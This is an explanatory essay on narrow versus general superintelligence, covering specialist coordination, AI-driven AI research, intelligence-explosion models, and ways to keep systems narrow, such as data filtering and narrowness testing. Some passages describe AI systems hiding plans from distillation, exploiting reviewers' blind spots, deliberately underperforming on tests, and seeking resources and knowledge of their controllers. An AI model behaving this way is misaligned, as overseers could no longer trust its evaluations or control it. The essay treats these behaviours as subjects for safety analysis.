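An engineering superintelligence could probably build good systems for many fields, but superhuman ones mainly where success can be measured quickly and easily. It might soon build a superhuman programmer or chip designer. A superhuman diplomat would take longer to build, and its ability would be harder to verify.

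### Combining specialists under a coordinator

A system could also reach many fields by working with specialists that already exist. Drexler described this idea, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. A service is a task that an AI system performs, such as translating a letter or designing a pump. The collection of services becomes comprehensive because one of them is the development of new services.

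On this view, general intelligence is equivalent to a general ability to develop new capabilities, and no single system needs to have all of them. Adding a capability also doesn't require any system to modify itself. If an airline needed to answer noise complaints, developers could use AI tools to build a program for that without changing the aircraft-design system.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific arrangement, which they call a society of domain-specific superintelligences. A small general language model splits each request and sends the parts to specialist models. For a question about a new drug, it might consult one specialist in biochemistry and another in law, and the two would then reconcile their findings.

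Each specialist would learn from an explicit description of its field, such as a formal language for mathematics or the database of medical facts behind QwQ-Med-3. Belova and colleagues expect that adding specialists and improving the coordinator would let the society approach the breadth of AGI. They also expect the society to use much less energy than one large model, because only the relevant specialists would run for each request.

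The proposal faces some of the difficulties of any large engineering organisation. The coordinator has to recognise which fields a problem involves, and a problem with a new kind of aircraft may not look like any specialist's job. Errors can also accumulate. If a request needs ten answers, each specialist is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that every answer is right is:

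0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A coordinator could improve on this by spotting wrong answers, which is another reason it might need some of the specialists' breadth. The society also depends on someone having described the field well enough to train a specialist, which is easier for anatomy than for winning an aviation authority's trust.

Whether a system should get credit for the breadth it gains from specialist models depends on who provided them. If an engineering superintelligence consults a legal model that another company built, the combined system is general in effect, but the engineering system alone may not be. If the engineering system could have built the legal model itself, it could already reach law indirectly.

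### AI systems that improve AI

An AI system might also build a better version of itself, or better tools for the people who develop it. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of improvement, and some of it is already happening.

AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling in Google's data centres and sped up part of the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on. According to Google DeepMind, it made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 such improvements, each cutting the remaining time by 1%. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said they took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

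AlphaChip is more specialised. It arranges blocks of circuitry on a computer chip so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts at least as good as human engineers' in less than six hours. It was trained by reinforcement learning, and practice on earlier chips helped it with new ones. Google used AlphaChip for the chips on which the company trains its AI models.

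Other researchers disputed these results. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software generally did better. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper left out information needed to check its claims. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in 2024 but did not retract the paper.

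Google says that AlphaChip has contributed to three generations of its AI chips, and that in the parts AlphaChip laid out on the latest generation, the wires were about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is evidence that it is useful, but doesn't show that it beats the best alternative. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Google's designs are confidential.

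Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its family of general language models, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible, because the work that AI doesn't speed up still limits how fast the whole project can go, as test flights do for the airliner. If tasks are done one after another and AI completes a quarter of the work instantly, the project goes only a third faster. The remaining work may also include the slowest parts, such as waiting for computers to finish large experiments.

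Cunningham and colleagues collect other signs that AI is helping. Anthropic engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code isn't necessarily better. In an April 2026 comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

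Cunningham and colleagues report that the same models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely pass tests of complex debugging. An optimisation problem has a score to improve, while debugging often starts with working out what has gone wrong.

### When improvement speeds up by itself

Even if AI gives useful help, an intelligence explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first paper described making a sheet, attaching a few wires and measuring its behaviour at low temperature, and the work won a Nobel prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment could involve stacking several perfect sheets, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath.

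Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this effect with a returns parameter:

r = the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort

Here "software doubles" means that the same computers can do twice as much AI work. "Total research effort" includes all the research since the field began. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. Doubling the software then doubles the number of AI researchers that the computers can run. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

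2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research from twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long. If r is 2, it needs only about 1.41 times as much research, so it takes about 71% as long. Starting with a doubling that takes a year, the times are:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 8.5 months |
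| Third | 48 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 4.2 months |

When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. When r stays at 2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. This can't happen in reality, because r would fall as software approached its physical limits, and training a new model would still take some time.

Estimates of r are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts still disagree so much because studies of the question have relied on flawed data and models. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human intelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

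Real development adds delays that the formula leaves out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how long an improvement in AI takes to speed up research, and allows for some of the possible gain being lost during development. An aircraft-design AI that invented a better chip, for example, would have to wait for a factory to make it. By then, its developers might have changed the software that the chip was supposed to speed up.

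### A rough estimate for 2026

Eth and Davidson's parameter describes a world where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

Progress in AI would speed up without more people or computers if:

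return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research as 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity they use 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven index points. The condition then holds if each point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

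They compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would less than double research effort. Progress would therefore slow unless companies kept adding people and computers.

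The comparison is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only one part of research. The threshold is also uncertain. They list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and switching to a different estimate while keeping the other numbers fixed changes the result considerably.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
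|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. However, technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, but is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon. The growth of AI companies doesn't settle the question, since it also reflects rising spending on chips and staff.

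### Whether other abilities improve too

Even if AI systems rapidly became better at improving AI, they might not become better at law or medicine. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the case for an intelligence explosion needs an extra condition to rule this out. He considers an ability that a system can use to build another system with more of that ability. For the results to matter widely, this ability must correlate with the other abilities people care about.

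Chip layout shows how the condition can fail. If each version of a layout program designed chips that made the next version better at layout, then after ten rounds the program might be far better than human engineers at layout and still have no knowledge of contracts. Faster chips would help lawyers who use computers, but they wouldn't enable the program to do legal work.

The condition is easier to meet when the ability that is improving is AI research in general. Developers could use a better training method for a legal model as well as for an engineering one. The improvements would have to work in both fields, and the legal model would need suitable data and tests, but engineering skill itself wouldn't have to transfer to law.

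Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which affect the economy. Only the narrow ones need to be part of the feedback loop, so AI research could speed up without a similar change in the rest of the economy. They think this is more likely in the near term than a general speed-up, because software and mathematics are easier to check than most other work.

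The narrow loop could also run out of things to improve. If a calculation already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, no program can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. And if training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, making one ten times as efficient reduces the total by only 45%. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for this reason, with AI making rapid progress on some parts of its own development and then being held back by the others.

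A narrow system might still make a discovery that helps in every field. One example they give is a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. With such a method, an aircraft designer could build specialists for fields that have little data, and Chalmers's condition would be much easier to satisfy.

### Catastrophe without general ability

A narrow system's work can have disastrous effects. John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, uses "savant" to mean software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few fields. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he argues that savants are a more urgent danger than general superintelligence because a person can supply whatever a savant lacks.

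Sotos separates the intelligence that makes decisions from the means it uses to affect the world, such as weapons, biotechnology or words. An intelligence with no such means is harmless, while an ordinary human mind with powerful means can kill millions. Because people already control dangerous technologies, he thinks malicious people with savants will pose most of the threats long before a superintelligence does. An engineering superintelligence with no social skills could be useful to an aggressive government, which would already have money, soldiers and a plan.

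Sotos supports this with a calculation. Suppose that *N* people are able to end civilisation, and that each independently has the same small probability *P* of doing so in any year. The number of years after which there is a 50% chance that one of them has done it is approximately:

0.693 ÷ (*N* × *P*)

With 3,000 people and a probability of one in a million each, this gives 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same probability shortens it by only 28 days, because one more makes less difference when many people already have the ability.

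The obvious objection is that a superintelligence might be much more dangerous than any one person. Sotos considers a system with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to adding 50,000 people. By his formula, this would cut the 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is closer and more probable than software that wants to kill everyone. The formula can't support this judgement about the future, and the probabilities in his examples are also assumptions.

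The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same defence might stop many attackers at once, and copies of one savant might give all of them the same help. Savants can also help defenders, for instance by detecting an attack sooner, so their spread could raise or lower the risk. Sotos expects savants to come before a superintelligence because a superintelligence must include their skills, but a developer could improve one general model in many fields at the same time.

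His argument still counts against treating narrowness as a guarantee of safety. If a design is dangerous and someone is willing to build it, it doesn't matter that the system that produced it has no skills outside its field. Sotos recommends restricting access to dangerous technologies and protecting them against misuse, which would help against people, savants and general systems. Even a superintelligence would need time to obtain physical things that don't exist yet, and people might be able to stop it first.

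## Keeping a specialist system narrow

A superhuman aircraft-designing AI that knew nothing about people could still produce a dangerous design, but it would have trouble persuading anyone to build it. This is why some people who worry about advanced AI want superhuman systems to stay narrow. They hope to get better aircraft and medicines without a machine that can deceive its operators or make plans for the wider world.

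A developer can try to keep a system narrow by limiting its knowledge, what it can learn, or what it can do with its answers. One limit doesn't replace another, because a system with very little knowledge can still learn fast.

### Separating learning from knowledge

The 2015 report in which Drexler proposed a superintelligent designer of hypersonic aircraft is mainly about making such systems safe. He assumes that AI systems can already improve AI systems quickly, that nobody understands what is inside them, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway. Narrow systems would give researchers more time to work out how to control general ones, and might help with that work.

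His method starts by having an AI system rewrite itself as the shortest program that can still learn:

Improve(AI, AI, shortest program that passes the tests) → distilled learner

The AI appears twice because it both does the rewriting and supplies the program to rewrite. The tests come after lessons, so the program must be able to learn a subject but doesn't need to know it in advance. A vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the shortest program would leave it out. The learner couldn't work out the missing words by reasoning, since logic can't reveal what English speakers call a wing. Plans for acting in the outside world also depend on particular facts, such as names and places, so Drexler expects distillation to remove most such plans too.

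Developers would then turn copies of this nearly empty learner into specialists:

1. Teach each copy one speciality and record everything it receives, which Drexler calls knowledge metering.
2. Distil each copy again, keeping only what its speciality needs. This can remove its ability to learn.
3. Start every task from the same saved state, so that nothing from one task remains for the next.
4. Connect the specialists through fixed formats, such as equations and part specifications.

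A hostile system might hide its plans inside structures that the learner needs. Drexler answers that distillation could replace those structures with shorter ones that do the same job, without anyone having to understand the originals. But the hostile system might write the replacements itself. The method's safety therefore depends on his assumption that AI systems become able to improve AI before they become dangerous planners, or that developers can go back to an early saved version and proceed more carefully.

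It is also unclear how far a language model's ability to learn can be separated from its knowledge. The ability to pick up a new procedure from a few examples comes largely from pretraining on an enormous amount of text, and nobody has publicly shown how to keep that ability while discarding the knowledge.

### The parts of Drexler's engineering system

The engineering system that Drexler outlined, with its chat-and-sketch bot and catalogue of designs, applies this method by giving each part only the knowledge it needs for its job. The table shows how this might work if an engineer asked for a heat-resistant nose panel.

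| Part | Its job | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | Ask how hot, how heavy and for how long, and draw the answer | Everyday language about panels, and the user's preferences |
| Specification generator | Turn the conversation into a formal description of loads, temperatures and limits | The field's formal notation |
| Specification explainer | Report that no panel can meet both the weight limit and the temperature | The same notation, and how to put it in terms the bot can present |
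| Design generators | Propose panels, from scratch or by adapting old ones | Materials and shapes |
| Design evaluators | Score each proposal against the description | Physical limits and measures of performance |
| Simulation server | Calculate how heat moves through a panel | Physics |
| Catalogue and curator | Store designs that are both new and good, and index them | What counts as new and good |

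The generators and evaluators loop until a design is good enough or the explainer has to go back to the user.

If the other safeguards start every task from the same saved state, the design generators can't remember what worked last time. The catalogue lets the system build up experience in the form of designs, which serve as rules of thumb, such as which panel to start with for a given amount of heat. The curator can also store a design with adjustable dimensions, so that one entry covers many requests. Engineers could read the catalogue and delete entries, which is much easier than finding a particular memory in a network's weights.

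The arrangement works best for parts like panels. A formal description of a cockpit would have to include pilots' reach and reaction times, which would give the design generators facts about people. Drexler acknowledges that some tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and that it may be very hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge.

He also has two broader reservations. One is that specialists that are safe individually can be unsafe together, because their combined abilities can be much broader than those of any one specialist. For example, someone might add a contracts specialist and a negotiating specialist to the aircraft system, each harmless when tested alone, and end up with a system that can pursue projects nobody intended.

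Drexler's other reservation is that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum, because both involve choosing means to reach an end. Planning a series of test flights falls between them. The planner has to decide what to test first, but may also have to consider who controls the airspace and what to do if they refuse permission. Drexler does not say where on this continuum a tool becomes a dangerous agent.

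### Training without models of people

In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a related proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect the network to check that it wasn't processing information about anything else. A model with little information about people would be much worse at tricking them.

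Hubinger saw several problems with this. A model that considers only its own technical problems could still create another model that considers the outside world. A model that designs aircraft might do this if a general learning program made the best autopilot. STEM AI would also do little to make other AI systems safe, since that requires thinking about what people want. It could therefore speed up the technology needed for more dangerous AI without helping anyone control that AI.

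The proposal draws on *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that systems without models of people are easier to check. Their example is an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. If the system knows what people approve of, its plan may look good only because it suits the reviewers' tastes. A good-looking plan is better evidence of a good one when the system knows about transport but not about the reviewers.

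The size of this effect depends on how well the system can exploit the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose that half of a system's aircraft cabin layouts are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The share of approved layouts that are good is:

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82%

If the system learns what reviewers overlook, and they now approve 80% of its bad layouts, the share of approved layouts that are good falls to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%. Keeping the system ignorant of reviewers doesn't remove the problem completely. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a weaker pressure to remain, because developers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system may gradually select for designs that fool them.

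They also think programming errors would be more dangerous in a system that models people. An error that reversed the system's goal would probably do more harm if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant list serious difficulties with their own idea. A transport system is for people, so a machine can infer facts about them from the task, and it can infer something about an author even from a puzzle. It is hard to specify a useful task completely without relying on the machine to understand what the user meant. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to perform some tasks.

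Garrabrant later discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding models of people was that it might be feasible to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful about telling whether its thoughts about people were honest or manipulative. Shah was more optimistic about supervision, and thought it would be very hard to train a good general reasoner without having it learn from people. Both accepted a trade-off. If people judge only a system's results, it may reach them by strange and risky reasoning, but if they also judge its reasoning, it learns more about them.

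Shah thought a STEM system might be the safer choice while it was only somewhat more intelligent than people, but he was much more worried about far more capable versions. A system with goals of its own might want more resources. It would then have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and it could do so very quickly. He still favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

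### Filtering the training data

Most developers start with a huge collection of text, so a more practical way to withhold knowledge is to remove unwanted subjects before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. Their strict filter removed all such documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version ran some of them through a small classifier to decide which to keep.

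The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on the withheld biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the withheld subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still a modest attack, taking about 17 hours on two powerful chips. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The team that made the biology collection spent more than $200,000 on it, similar collections and their tests.

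However, the filtered models could use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary in the prompt. Another defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's internal activity on chosen subjects, made the models worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied the missing facts. So a model that can read but has never seen a contract might still be able to interpret one if its user pastes in a chapter on contract law.

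This weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. The company could train the model without sensitive knowledge and keep that knowledge in a database that only trusted users can access.

Filtering training data more finely can remove more unwanted knowledge with less harm to neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Unwanted knowledge often appears in documents about something else. For example, GPT-2, an earlier language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English text.

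Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. A model trained on unfiltered data could have predicted medical text equally well with less than one seven-thousandth as much computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging, although even the largest model was small compared with leading systems.

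These experiments removed one subject from a general model. An engineering specialist would need nearly everything except one subject removed. Filtering out that much data might also remove much of what teaches a model to read and reason. Knowledge about people is particularly hard to remove because it is in almost every kind of text, including accident reports and maintenance manuals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. If they are right, filtering might keep an aircraft-design model ignorant of virology much more easily than of human weaknesses.

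### Inferring withheld facts

A model may also work out a fact that the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and cities labelled only with codes such as "City 50337". No training document identified City 50337 as Paris, and every known city in its training examples was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. After training, the model could often name the city, its country and a food people eat there, with no written reasoning and none of the distances in the prompt.

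Models could also infer a coin's bias from individual tosses, and a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all.

The experiment also made inference fairly easy. The model was given about 5,000 examples for each unknown place, and it already had a lot of geographic knowledge, including the location of Paris. A specialist that had never learned city names could perhaps have inferred the location, but not the name Paris.

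A system that designs aircraft could learn about people from the specifications. Seat widths and control heights indicate the size of human bodies, and stricter noise limits at night suggest that people sleep then. These facts are harmless, but they show how hard it would be for a developer to list everything the training data implies.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts stated in earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples they see later. It also describes experiments in which models absorbed information more readily from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. A single accurate document that gets past a filter might therefore teach a model more than its length suggests.

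### Checking that a system is narrow

The obvious way to check for narrowness is to test the system on subjects it should know nothing about. But the tests have to measure knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard biology test, where random guessing among four answers would score 25%. To prevent such tricks, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A thorough check of the aircraft designer would go further:

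1. Ask about law, medicine and persuasion in several formats, with and without worked examples in the prompt.
2. Try to bring out hidden knowledge, for example by disturbing the network's internal activity.
3. Train a copy briefly on each excluded subject. If it improves much faster than a comparable model that never had the knowledge, the knowledge was probably there already.
4. Supply the missing facts, or a search engine, and repeat the questions.
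5. Give the system computing power and ask it to build a program for an excluded field.

The last three steps are necessary because a system can know very little and still be able to learn many subjects. Drexler's distilled learner would fail every examination in law and medicine, so it would score as extremely narrow on a test of knowledge alone. Yet it would be the most general part of his scheme, since it could learn either subject.

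Passing all five steps would still leave room for rare successes. If a system has probability *p* of persuading an inspector to break a safety rule, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate, there is only about a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row. But with a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 74%, so the test would probably miss it. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about a thousand successes.

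The test attempts may also be weaker than what a determined user would try. O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs can only set a lower bound on a model's risk, because someone else may find a better attack. A capable system might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. The result applies only to the system the inspectors tested, so if the buyer later connects it to the internet or to another company's legal model, someone has to test the combination.

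### Proposals to build only narrow systems

Several prominent figures want narrowness to be a policy goal. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these traits, such as AlphaFold, which is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous.

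Aguirre proposes capping computing power at 10²⁷ calculations to train a model and 10²⁰ per second to run it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Limits on computing are easier to enforce than limits on breadth, because inspectors can count chips. But they restrict size and speed, so they could stop a very large aircraft simulator and allow a small general model. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, developers could do about nine times as much with the same computing after two years, so the limits would have to fall.

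Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that people could control a general superintelligence indefinitely. He has recommended building narrow superhuman tools for particular problems, such as curing a disease. His position gives a strong reason to avoid general systems, but developers still have to work out how to keep a capable tool narrow.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people, works within limits and tends to be specific to one domain. One of his examples is medicine, where Microsoft had reported earlier that year that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. But MAI-DxO coordinates general language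 models, and it did best with OpenAI's o3. Microsoft uses the system for a specialised task, but the models inside it can do many other things.

This kind of narrowness is cheaper than Drexler's because the developer can start with a general model and restrict its use. It is also easier to undo. An aircraft company could confine a general model to design work by blocking other requests, but someone who stole the weights could remove the block.

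Critics also doubt that restricted systems can compete. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act for themselves will tend to beat tools that only give advice. Systems that act for themselves don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and they can learn faster by choosing which data to collect and which experiments to run. For example, an AI system that designs aircraft might learn more from each test flight if it chose the flights itself than if it had to use whatever results people gave it.

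General models add to this pressure, because they have already overtaken specialist systems in some fields. A company that kept its aircraft-design system narrow might lose orders to one that didn't. Companies would find it easier to keep their systems narrow if regulators required it of every manufacturer, or if it made a design much easier to certify.
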